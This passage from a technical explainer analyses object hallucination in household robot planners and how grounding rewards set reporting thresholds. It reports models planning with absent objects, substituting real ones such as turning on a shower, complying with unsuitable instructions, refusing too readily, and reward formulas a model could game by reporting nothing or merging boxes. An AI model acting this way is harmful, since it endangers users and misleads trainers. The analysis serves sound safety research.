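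| One level, threshold 1.5 | 30% | 0.74 |
| One level, threshold 2.5 | 90% | 0.38 |
| Two levels | 90% red, 30% amber | 0.33 |
| Two levels, with amber alerts weakening the response to red | 80% red, 30% amber | 0.40 |

Two alert levels, amber and red, cost the least as long as the amber alerts do not reduce operators' attention to the red ones. If operators responded to red alerts ten percentage points less often, the loss would outweigh the gain from having two levels. Such a drop is a real possibility because there would be almost nine amber alerts for every red one.

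The form of the alert matters for the same reason. Drivers in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* moved over faster for an approaching emergency vehicle after a sound than after a visual message. Pilots in the cockpit experiments also detected conflicts more accurately with sound when alerts were less frequent. When a lower threshold made alerts more frequent, this advantage nearly disappeared and sound seemed to disturb tracking slightly, although neither difference was statistically firm. One sensible design would use sound only for red alerts and show amber ones silently, but the cockpit experiments did not test that combination.

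More than two alert levels may not help much. Zirk and colleagues tested a system with four levels, including silence, because they suspected that people would treat the two lower levels alike and the two higher levels alike. An operator who did that would in effect be using an ordinary alarm with a high threshold.

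## Household agents that plan around absent objects

A household robot that takes instructions in ordinary language often uses a language model to turn them into a plan. If a person asks for something that is not in the house, the model has to detect that it is missing. If the plan includes the object anyway, the robot acts on a hallucinated object, even though its cameras may have worked perfectly.

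### The HEAL experiments

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, measured how often this happens. They tested 12 language models on tasks from two simulated homes, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each model received an instruction and a text list of the objects in the scene, with the states each object could be in. It then wrote a set of goals, such as "washing machine: on", for other software to carry out. The researchers built 2,574 prompts in which the task and the scene disagreed in one of four ways:

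- **Distractor:** the instruction mentions an extra object that is not in the scene, such as a microwave on the way to the laundry.
- **Removal:** the scene lacks an object that the task needs.
- **Synonym:** the scene list uses another name, such as "washer" for "washing machine".
- **Contradiction:** the scene comes from an unrelated task, so nothing the task needs is there.

The table shows what percentage of the objects in the models' VirtualHome plans did not exist in the scene.

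| Model | Ordinary prompt | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 19.7 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 57.1 |

The researchers summarise the increase as up to 40 times the rate on ordinary prompts, though some increases in their results are larger. The ratio mostly reflects how rarely a model errs on ordinary prompts. The distilled DeepSeek model's rate only tripled, but it was the highest of any model in all five columns.

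The synonym results exaggerate the problem. A model that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" has identified the right object, and the error matters only if the robot's software needs an exact match. Most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent trouble with synonyms probably comes from such differences in wording.

The other errors are harder to excuse because the models had a correct list of what was in the room, so the fault lay in planning rather than perception. Some of the smaller models wrote out their reasoning. One wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, concluded that the task implied one, and added it. Reasoning did not reliably help larger models either. In the contradiction tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash named absent objects about twice as often with reasoning switched on (36.0 percent) as with it off (18.4 percent).

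In a small side test, three models that accept images planned from a picture of the scene, the text list, or both. With distractors, the plans included 32 to 47 percent of the absent objects when the models had only the picture, 30 to 41 percent with only the list, and 24 to 36 percent with both. Replacing the picture with a perfect list helped only a little, which also suggests that poor visual recognition was a minor part of the problem.

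### Correcting the plan, and the shower

Chakraborty and colleagues then tested whether three of the smaller models could correct their plans after feedback. One message stated only that the plan was inconsistent with the scene, and another listed the absent objects. For Llama 3 8B, the share of absent objects that appeared in the plan changed as follows.

| | No feedback | General feedback | Feedback naming the objects |
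|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 61% | 46% | 0% |
| Contradiction | 66% | 59% | 25% |

The model could easily drop a distractor because the task didn't depend on it. When the task contradicted the scene, the only correct answer was to give up the task. A quarter of the absent objects stayed in the plan even after the model was given feedback listing them.

Feedback can name the missing objects only if the system knows which ones are missing. If the objects present are given as a text list, ordinary software can easily compare every name in the plan with the list and block any plan that includes an unlisted object. This check would catch nearly all the invented objects in the experiment. In a real home, its reliability would depend on the accuracy of the list. If the camera had missed a cup, the check would block a good plan to fetch it.

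It also would not catch a model that substitutes a real object for the missing one. One model, told to turn on a washing machine in a scene with a bathroom and a shower but no washing machine, set the goal of turning on the shower, which would leave water running for no reason if a robot carried out the plan. In another case, the model correctly stated that there was no cat to stroke, then planned to pick up some clothes and hold them instead. These plans contain no hallucinated object, so they count as successes on both of the study's measures of hallucination.

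Many plans named no absent object but still contained steps. Among the contradiction plans that named no absent object, 66 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 19 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's were empty or refusals. When only some of the needed objects were missing, the figures fell to 6 and 7 percent. The study counts anything except an empty plan or refusal as wrong in that case, which is strict, because a useful robot might still load the clothes and mention that the soap is missing.

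### Why CHAIR cannot register a missed object

The percentages in the first table are a measure called CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed for judging image captions:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}}$$

CHAIR is the share of named objects that are not actually present, which equals 1 minus precision. It does not count objects that are present but never named. Suppose a room contains ten objects and a child. A system that names five of the objects and misses the child has a CHAIR of 0. A system that names all ten objects, the child and one imaginary vase has a worse CHAIR of 1/12, or about 8 percent.

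Rohrbach and colleagues wrote that leaving out an important object is also a failure, but that captions are summaries and need not list everything. That is reasonable for a caption but much less so for a robot about to move. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall alongside CHAIR, so that a model cannot look better just by naming fewer objects.

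HEAL also reports how many of the required goals each plan included when the task was possible, which gives some evidence on omissions. On one set of ordinary prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash included 50 percent of the goals, the lowest of the five models compared, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet included 68 percent. Gemini's very low hallucination rate may therefore come partly from leaving things out.

The other common measure, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced the original version, in which half the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent ones. A wrong "no" is a miss and a wrong "yes" is a false alarm, so POPE can measure both errors. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common across the image collection, or because they often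 appear with objects in the picture. The last kind is the hardest because a model can guess "fork" from seeing a plate.

HEAL uses the name POPE for a narrower measure, the share of known absent objects that appear in the plan. This is a false alarm rate, with no matching hit rate. It can differ sharply from CHAIR, the share of objects named in the plan that are absent. On BEHAVIOR's contradiction prompts, Gemma 2 9B had a CHAIR of 73 percent but a POPE of only 20 percent. A model that writes very short plans for impossible tasks can get figures like these, because a few absent objects make up most of a short list.

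### From yes-or-no answers to d' and a threshold

When a test has questions of both kinds, its results convert directly into the terms of signal detection theory. Let H be the hit rate, F the false alarm rate, and z the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad m = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here m is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so it equals the earlier c minus d'/2. The model is biased towards answering yes when m is negative and no when m is positive.

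Two hypothetical models each answer 80 percent of a balanced test correctly. The first finds 95 percent of present objects but reports 35 percent of absent ones as present. The second finds 65 percent of present objects and wrongly reports 5 percent of absent ones. For the first model, d' is 1.645 + 0.385, or 2.03, and m is −½ × (1.645 − 0.385), or −0.63. The last two rows of the table give each model's average penalty per case in two household situations, counting each false alarm as 1.

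| | Leans towards yes | Leans towards no |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 65% |
| False alarm rate | 35% | 5% |
| Accuracy when half the objects are present | 80% | 80% |
| d' | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| m | −0.63 | +0.63 |
| Cost: cup present in 1 case in 10, errors equally bad | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Cost: child present in 1 case in 100, miss 1,000 times as bad | 0.85 | 3.55 |

The two models tell present from absent objects equally well and have the same accuracy on the test. But one model's errors do four times as much harm as the other's when looking for cups, and the reverse is true when looking for children.

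Real models differ in the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

Converting the rates to d' can also show that a large gap in accuracy comes mostly from a difference in the threshold for answering yes. On POPE's random questions in 2023, MiniGPT-4 answered 78 percent correctly and LLaVA only 54 percent, because LLaVA said yes to almost everything. Their published rates imply nearly the same d', about 1.5. The estimate for LLaVA is uncertain because it rests on about three misses in 1,500 questions, and at such extremes it depends heavily on assuming that the curves are normal.

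### Newer models still report what is not there

HEAL's models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness, at least when they aren't told that they can decline. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, showed models photographs from robot datasets and gave them instructions they should not carry out. In 1,250 cases, the instruction named an object that was not in the picture. GPT-5.4 declined or asked for clarification in 10 percent of these cases, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, in 32 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 59 percent. More reasoning again made things worse. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 13 percent of these instructions without reasoning and 5 percent at its highest reasoning setting.

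These figures probably overstate the problem. An object missing from one photograph may still be in the room, and the researchers told the models in the prompt that they could move around. Yet they counted as failures some plans to look for the object and then pick it up. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide which objects were absent, and this may have helped that model's own score.

When the researchers changed the prompt to tell GPT-5.4 Mini that it could decline and list when it should, it declined 88 percent of a sample of the unsuitable instructions, up from 15 percent. But every instruction in the test was unsuitable, so a robot that refused everything would score 100 percent. The result therefore doesn't show whether the new prompt helped the model recognise bad instructions or just made it refuse more.

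An experiment that tests both present and missing parts can separate these explanations. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited 175 photographs of ordinary objects to make 452 pictures, each missing one essential part, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar. They showed nine current models each edited picture and its original separately and asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models were right 94 to 100 percent of the time on the originals, but they correctly answered "not visible" for only 40 to 70 percent of the edited pictures, compared with 98 percent for people.

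The table converts some of these results, counting either "visible" answer as a yes. It includes two detectors, OWLv2 and YOLOE, which search a picture for any object or part the user names.

| System | Reports the part when present | Reports the part when removed | Balanced accuracy | d' | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 29.9% | 84% | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 45.8% | 76% | 2.3 | −1.0 |
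| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 53.1% | 73% | 2.8 | −1.5 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 60.4% | 68% | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| OWLv2 | 85.8% | 74.1% | 56% | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| YOLOE | 16.6% | 9.5% | 54% | 0.3 | +1.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has much lower balanced accuracy than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its d' is at least as high. It got only one original wrong, so its d' of 2.8 is imprecise. A standard correction for extreme rates, which *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies to similar yes-or-no questions, lowers it to about 2.6. Even so, the accuracy gap between the two models seems to come from GPT-6.1 Sol's lower threshold for reporting a part, and a stricter threshold might close it. MiMo has a different problem, because its d' is also low. The two detectors have nearly equal accuracy but tend to err in opposite directions, and no threshold would make either useful for this task.

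All nine models lean towards answering yes. This is sensible for everyday pictures, because nearly every bicycle has a handlebar, but bad for a robot that checks equipment. If the robot hallucinates a guard on a saw that has none, it misses the hazard.

Luo and colleagues also tried a different prompt on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, telling it to act as a careful visual inspector and work step by step. Its correct "not visible" answers rose from 29 to 46 percent, but its false reports of absence on the originals also rose, from about 3 to 7.5 percent. These rates give a d' of 1.35 before and 1.33 after, while m moved from −1.2 to −0.8. The new prompt therefore changed the threshold but barely affected the model's ability to tell the pictures apart. *Represented but misread* (2026) similarly found that changing the order of the answer options mainly moved the threshold in language models'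 judgements of text. Much of the improvement from Yeke and colleagues' prompt was probably also a change of threshold, and their models would probably refuse more good instructions too.

Luo and colleagues gave the nine models a simulated detector report saying the part was absent. When the report came after the model's first answer, correct answers rose by 6 to 30 points, but 44 to 85 percent of the initial errors remained. They supplied the report only with edited pictures, where it was true, so it is unclear whether the models evaluated the report or simply accepted it.

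The models may already contain some of the evidence. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity distinguished edited pictures from originals better than the model's own answers did. That would fit HEAL's finding that models can have the right information and still plan badly. But the classifier may have detected traces of the editing rather than the missing part.

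### Tests with both absent and hidden objects

A robot that cannot see an object has to decide whether to keep looking. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) tested this decision in simulated homes with three planning methods, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. In some runs they removed an object the task needed. The robot should then search the likely places, report the problem and finish the rest of the task. In other runs they hid the object in a closed container, so giving up early would be a miss.

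All three methods did worse when objects were gone or hidden. ReAct, which chooses one action at a time, performed best, but its score for completing tasks efficiently fell by 14.0 percentage points when objects were gone and 18.8 points when they were hidden. In some failed runs with a missing object, it kept going back to places it had already searched.

Searching again is not always foolish. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the jug is somewhere in the kitchen, and a full search finds it 95 percent of the time if it is there. After one failed search, the probability that the jug is there is

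$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1} = 0.31.$$

After a second failed search, the chance that the robot has missed the object is 2 percent, if the two searches fail independently. A second search may well be worth the time, but a third rarely is. A robot that often misses objects also spends more time looking for objects that are not there, because it has to search longer before it can conclude that they are absent.

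Other recent tests also include both possible and impossible tasks. *Search, Ground, Plan* (2026) reports results separately for 20 scenes where the robot can do the task and 12 where it cannot. Separate scores are much more useful than one average, because a planner that never gives up and one that gives up too easily can have the same average. Developers also need separate scores to check whether training rewards meant to reduce hallucination have made the model miss more objects.

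### The costs change from task to task

A single household robot does many jobs, and which error is worse depends on the job. The examples in the table are based on reasoning, since there are no good injury or damage figures for such robots yet.

| Task | If the robot acts on something that is not there | If the robot fails to act on something that is there | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
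| Fetch a cup from a shelf | A wasted trip | The user has to get the cup | Moderate |
| Stop for a child on the stairs | A short pause | A fall and perhaps a serious injury | Very little |
| Pour hot tea into a cup | Tea on the table or on someone's lap | The user waits for the tea | Strong |
| Throw away waste paper | A lost letter | Paper stays on the table | Strong |
| Report that the stove is off | A possible fire | Someone walks back to check | Very strong |

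If the worse error in each case is 1,000 times as bad as the other, the robot should stop on the stairs once the probability that a child is there reaches 0.1 percent, but should report that the stove is off only when it is at least 99.9 percent sure. A single threshold would be badly wrong for one of these decisions.

The stove example also shows why designers have to state exactly what the system is detecting. If the robot wrongly concludes that a burner is off, the error is a false alarm if the system looks for burners that are off, and a miss if it looks for burners that are on. The danger is the same either way, but a team that aimed only to reduce false alarms would make the robot safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

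Benchmarks can also misjudge which error is worse. Yeke and colleagues count it as an error if a robot agrees to turn off a device that already looks off. That makes sense for a monitor, where the action is merely pointless. With a stove, turning the knob to "off" again does almost no harm, while declining because the burner looks off could leave it burning. A model trained to do well on that part of the test could learn to decline with stoves too.

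## Grounding rewards: what different formulas teach a model to report

Training sets how readily a model says an object is present, though a prompt can later shift this. Developers now often do part of that training with a grounding reward, a score that rises when the model marks real objects in an image and may fall when it draws boxes around nothing or misses objects. Every such score implies a confidence threshold for reporting an object, even if its designers never calculated one.

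### How a reward trains a model to mark objects

Each training image comes with labelled boxes around the objects the model should find. The model outputs the coordinates of its own boxes, and a program compares them with the labelled ones, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and many rewards count a box as correct if its IoU is at least about 0.5.

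A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The program gives each answer a reward r and compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.31, so their A values are roughly +1.3, +0.6, −1.0 and −1.0.

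The simplest rewards deal with one object per prompt. *EGM* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to find objects from descriptions such as "vase with handle". Half of the reward is the IoU, and the other half is a bonus for an IoU above 0.5. The model with 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 235 billion on a standard test and ran 5.9 times as fast. But a wrong box never earns less than no box, so the reward doesn't discourage guessing. Because every training prompt describes something in the picture, the model also gets no practice at recognising that an object is absent.

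### The threshold hidden in a reward

Suppose a reward pays a for each hit and charges b for each false detection and c for each miss. (In this section b and c are penalties, not the base rate and the threshold.) Let p be the probability that a box the model is considering would count as correct. Reporting the box earns pa − (1 − p)b on average, and leaving it out earns −pc. Reporting is better when pa − (1 − p)b is greater than −pc, which rearranges to

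$$p > \frac{b}{a + b + c}.$$

This is the earlier cost rule, with b as the cost of a false alarm and a + c as the cost of a miss.

A reward of +1 for a hit, −1 for a false detection and −1 for a miss sets the threshold for reporting an object at 1/3, even though the two penalties are equal. A miss forgoes the +1 for a hit as well as incurring the penalty, so it counts as twice as bad as a false detection. If the designers raise the penalty for a miss to 8 and leave the rest alone, the threshold falls to 1/10.

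Paying more for hits has the same effect on the threshold as charging more for misses. In GRPO the two are exactly interchangeable. All the answers in a group concern the same image, with the same number of objects N, so the total reward is

$$(a + c) \times \text{hits} - b \times \text{false detections} - cN.$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the program subtracts the group mean. A reward with no explicit penalty for misses can therefore still penalize them heavily.

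The derivation assumes that the rewards for different boxes add up and that the model has a usable sense of p. The second assumption is doubtful. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, drew a model's own box on the image and asked the model whether the box was correct. The answers correlated only weakly with the truth (about 0.22), and the model gave correct boxes an average probability of only about 40 percent. A reward can still move the model's threshold for reporting, because training only requires the model to report more readily when the evidence is stronger, not to state its confidence. But the model will probably apply that threshold unreliably.

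The training images matter too, because the model learns p from them. If half of them show a person, but the robot works in a warehouse where only one image in a thousand does, the robot will overestimate the probability that a dark shape is a person and stop more often than it would with an accurate p.

### Precision alone and recall alone

A model can raise its precision by reporting fewer objects. Suppose a picture shows ten possible people, and the model has 95 percent confidence in one and 60 percent in each of the others. Its expected precision is 95 percent if it reports only the first, but 63.5 percent if it reports all ten. Adding a box raises expected precision only when the model's confidence in it is higher than the average for the boxes already reported, so a reward for precision alone teaches the model to report only the object with the highest confidence. If an empty answer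 earns the full reward because it contains no false boxes, the model does best by never reporting anything.

A household robot trained only to lower its CHAIR score, which is 1 minus precision, would likewise learn to leave most of the objects in a room unreported.

A reward for recall alone has the opposite fault. A false box carries no penalty, so b and the threshold are both 0. The model scores best by covering the image with boxes of every size, since some will match real objects.

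### Multiplying precision by recall

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DIP-R1*, trained models to find individual people in crowded scenes, where existing models often drew one box around a whole group. Their reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{precision} \times (1 + \text{recall}),$$

with recall rounded to one of 100 steps. They give a clear reason for including recall. A reward for precision alone can score two answers equally even if one finds far more people, so it does nothing to reduce misses.

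The change helps, but the reward still favours caution. For example, a model has drawn ten boxes on a picture of 18 people, nine of them correct, and could add one more. The table shows how a correct or a false box would change several possible rewards. Treating the gain from a correct box as a + c and the loss from a false one as b gives the threshold for adding the box.

| Reward | Now | One more correct box | One more false box | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
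|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Precision × (1 + recall) | 1.350 | 1.414 | 1.227 | 66% | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.643 | 0.690 | 0.621 | 32% | 2.1 |
| F2 | 0.549 | 0.602 | 0.542 | 11% | 8.1 |
| Recall only | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0% | no limit |

At this point, the DIP-R1 reward treats a missed person as about half as bad as a false box. More generally, adding another box raises the expected reward only if the box's chance of being correct exceeds a threshold, which lies between about two-thirds of the current precision and the full current precision. Park and colleagues suggest that such models could help with public safety, where missing a person would usually be the worse error.

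Their results fit this reading, though other differences in training could also explain them. On the crowd images used in training, the reward-trained 3-billion-parameter model had an average precision of 35.5, compared with 33.3 for the same model after supervised training. Its average recall was lower, at 45.1 against 47.7. Park and colleagues observed that supervised models tended to produce strings of meaningless boxes, which would explain their higher recall and lower precision. On street scenes from another dataset, the reward-trained model scored higher on both measures.

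Park and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, on 500 images. Adding the precision-recall reward raised average precision from 34.6 to 36.6. Among the three designs considered here, this is the closest to an isolated test of such a reward. But average precision combines both kinds of error, so we can't tell from the gain how many more people the model found or how many more false boxes it drew.

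### Charging for each missed and false box

A designer can also simply charge for errors by number. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *VD-DeepStack*, did this for factory inspection. Their model compares a photograph of a part with a photograph of a sound one, answers yes or no to whether the part is defective, and draws boxes around any defects. If the part is defective and the model answers yes, it earns a bonus of

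$$0.5 \times \max(0,\; 1 - 0.2 \times \text{missed boxes} - 0.1 \times \text{false boxes}).$$

The formula gives no separate reward for a hit, so a is 0 and the threshold for adding a box is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 1/3. A missed defect is penalized twice as much as a false box. Once five missed defects or ten false boxes have used up the bonus, further errors don't lower the reward.

But this ratio applies only after the model has judged the part defective, and that judgement is rewarded separately. The model earns 1 point for the right yes or no and another for a valid answer format, which requires at least one box if the part is actually defective and no boxes if it is sound. For a part with at most one defect, the total reward is as follows.

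| Answer | Part is defective | Part is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with a correct box | 2.5 | 0 |
| Yes, with no box | 1.4 | 1 |
| No, with no box | 0 | 2 |

Comparing only the first and last rows, the model should switch from no to yes at a probability of 44 percent. Passing a defective part is therefore only 1.25 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, although the box penalties suggest a ratio of 2. Between 42 and 48 percent, however, a yes with no box (the middle row) has the highest expected reward, because it earns one point if the part is sound and most of the bonus if it isn't. Nothing indicates that the model learned to exploit this, but designers should calculate the expected reward of every possible answer, since the threshold depends on all the parts of a reward together.

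Reinforcement learning with this reward raised recall on both test sets for which Zhao and colleagues report results with and without it. On VisA, the share of defective parts that the model flagged rose from 76.6 to 79.6 percent, while precision fell from 90.4 to 86.5 percent. On MVTec 3D, recall rose from 72.4 to 73.9 percent and precision also improved. Box recall and precision rose slightly on both test sets. A lower threshold would also produce the higher recall and lower precision seen on VisA. However, the comparison adds or removes the whole reward, so the penalties for missed and false boxes may have contributed little to that change.

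### Why an F-score reward has no fixed cost ratio

An F-score is an obvious choice for a reward because a model scores poorly if it reports nothing or reports far too many objects. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used an F-score for most of its reward. The project, led from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, produced a general grounding model with a 4-billion-parameter language component.

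For each labelled object, their program finds the predicted box that overlaps it most and records the IoU, or 0 if that box has the wrong label. Let S be the sum of these overlaps, n the number of predicted boxes and m the number of labelled ones. The "set-completeness" reward is the F1 score with partial credit for overlap, which simplifies to

$$R_{\text{set}} = \frac{2S}{n + m}.$$

One reward has a weight of 0.7. A stricter reward, with a weight of 0.3, includes F1 scores at three levels of overlap and small penalties for duplicate and oversized boxes.

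The strict part is needed because one predicted box can earn credit for several objects. If two people stand so close that a single box around both has an IoU of 0.7 with each, that box scores 2 × 1.4/3, or 0.93. Two separate boxes, each with an IoU of 0.9, score 0.90. A model rewarded only for set-completeness would therefore score higher by merging the two people into one box, which is the error Park and colleagues were trying to remove.

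Strict overlap rules can teach a model not to report small objects. Yu and colleagues calculate that a box of the right size can be off sideways by at most a seventh of its width and still reach an IoU of 0.75. For a distant pedestrian 14 pixels wide, that is 2 pixels. A model may be certain that the pedestrian is there but unlikely to place the box that accurately, in which case p is low and the model can expect a higher reward for leaving the pedestrian out. A robot usually needs to know that the pedestrian is there much more than it needs an exact outline.

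The threshold that an F-score implies is easy to derive. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) writes the score in terms of recall and the number of objects reported. With T correct boxes among k reported and N objects present, its formula becomes

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,T}{\beta^2 N + k}.$$

Here β sets the weight on recall, so F1 has β = 1 and F2 has β = 2. One more box with probability p adds (1 + β²)p to the top on average and exactly 1 to the bottom. The fraction rises only if (1 + β²)p is greater than its present value. In a large dataset, the model therefore reaches the best attainable score, F*, by reporting everything with

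$$p > \frac{F^*}{1 + \beta^2}.$$

*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a threshold on the true probability is enough to reach the best F-measure. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that the threshold for F1 is half the best F1.

The threshold and the implied cost ratio, (1 + β²)/F* − 1, therefore both depend on how well the model can do. GroundAnything's autoregressive version, which writes its answer one token at a time, scored about 0.76 on Dense200, a set of crowded scenes, and 0.41 on VisDrone, where many objects are tiny. If those were the best attainable F1 scores, the thresholds would be 38 and 20 percent and the cost ratios 1.6 and 3.9. Relative to a false detection, a miss would count more than twice as heavily on VisDrone as on Dense200, only because VisDrone's objects are harder to find. The cost ratio of 1.8 that Taylor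 and colleagues calculated for their driving detector corresponds to a best F1 of about 0.71. In fog, where the best F1 would be lower, the same reward would imply a higher cost ratio.

Rewarding F1 can go badly wrong when the evidence is very poor. Lipton and colleagues show that a detector with no information gets its best F1 by reporting everything. If an object is present in 1 percent of cases, reporting it every time gives an F1 of just under 2 percent. The threshold for reporting is half of that, just under 1 percent, so every case passes it. A robot trained on F1 could therefore learn to stop constantly whenever its camera is useless. That might be sensible near people, but nobody would have decided it by weighing the harm of a stop against the harm of a collision.

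*Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) maximizes the F-score by training a series of classifiers, each with different costs for the two errors, and keeping the one with the highest F-score. The search selects those costs only for the F-score they produce, without any judgement about the harm each error causes.

When F1 is calculated separately for each image, empty scenes need their own rule. Suppose a scene contains at most one object. If a correct empty answer earns 1, the threshold for reporting the object is 50 percent. If it earns 0, the threshold is 0, because an empty answer then earns nothing whether or not the object is there. Yu and colleagues define their reward for images with at least one labelled object. That is reasonable for most grounding tests, but a patrolling robot would spend most of its time looking at scenes with nothing to report.

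The model's autoregressive version averaged 72.4 percent across 30 benchmarks, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 71.4. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, it found 81.5 percent of objects with a precision of 81.4 percent. The other version, which writes parts of its answer in parallel, found 81.0 percent, but its precision was only 70.4 percent. Both versions use the same reward formulas, so the formula alone doesn't determine the balance of errors. Yu and colleagues tested removing a whole training phase but didn't test removing individual parts of the reward. For a related task, marking objects with points, they used F2 instead of F1, which lowers the threshold for reporting an object from half the best score to a fifth of it. They don't describe either choice as a decision about how serious a miss is.

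### Penalties that state the threshold

Designers can instead choose a confidence threshold first and derive the reward from it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points.

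This is a special case of the reward above, with a = 1, b = t/(1 − t) and c = 0:

$$\frac{b}{a + b + c} = \frac{t/(1-t)}{1 + t/(1-t)} = t.$$

A target of 50 percent needs a penalty of 1, and a target of 90 percent needs a penalty of 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but this appears to be an error, since its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67 percent.

This scheme has no penalty for staying silent, but it can still be used for a robot that must not miss a child. Rewarding hits has the same effect on what the model reports as penalizing misses, so the formula can produce any threshold. To make a robot stop at a probability of 0.1 percent, the designers would set the reward for a hit to 1 and the penalty for a false detection to about 0.001.

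Kalai and colleagues intended the penalties for scoring tests rather than for training. They wrote that penalties would ideally match the real harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. The objection is weaker for a warehouse robot, whose makers know what it will do and roughly how much harm a collision would do. It applies more to a household robot with many jobs, but such a robot could benefit from their proposal to state the confidence target in the prompt. One model could then use a very low threshold for reporting hazards on the stairs and a very high one for reporting that the stove is off.

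### How dividing by the group's spread cancels the costs

Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to follow such targets, with the t/(1 − t) penalty and a different target for each prompt, but the model hallucinated about as often whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

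If every reward in a group becomes 1,000 times as large, so do the differences from the mean and the standard deviation. The factor cancels:

$$\frac{1000\,r - 1000\,\bar r}{1000\,\sigma} = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 in scenes with a child on the stairs doesn't make the model learn more from them than from scenes with a cup on a shelf, because the division cancels the multiplication.

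The ratio between the two errors can disappear as well. He and colleagues show that when a group contains only two different rewards, the values of A depend only on how many answers earned each. If a share ρ of the answers earned the higher reward, then

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

The result does not depend on the sizes of the rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, only the sign of the difference between their rewards matters.

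Groups with two rewards are exactly what a robot produces when it judges whether one person is in its way. If somebody is there, every answer is either a hit or a miss. If nobody is there, every answer is either a false detection or a correct silence. Consider a set of images that look alike to the model, a fraction p of which contain a person, and suppose the model reports a person in a share π of its answers. After the division, the gap between the values of A for reporting and for silence is

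$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

in both kinds of image, in favour of reporting where there is a person and against it where there is not. Training pushes the model towards reporting only if the first kind is more common, which means that p must exceed 50 percent. That holds for any values of a, b and c. Without the division, the gaps would be a + c and b, and the threshold would be b/(a + b + c) as intended.

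If people are as rare in the warehouse robot's training images as they are in the warehouse, the division raises the threshold from the intended 0.1 percent to 50 percent, and the robot would drive into almost four out of five people. Setting the penalty for a miss to 1,000, or to a million, would not change this.

The problem is smaller in crowded images, where one group of answers can contain many combinations of hits, misses and false boxes. The division keeps the relative sizes of the differences between their rewards within that image, but it still removes differences in importance between images.

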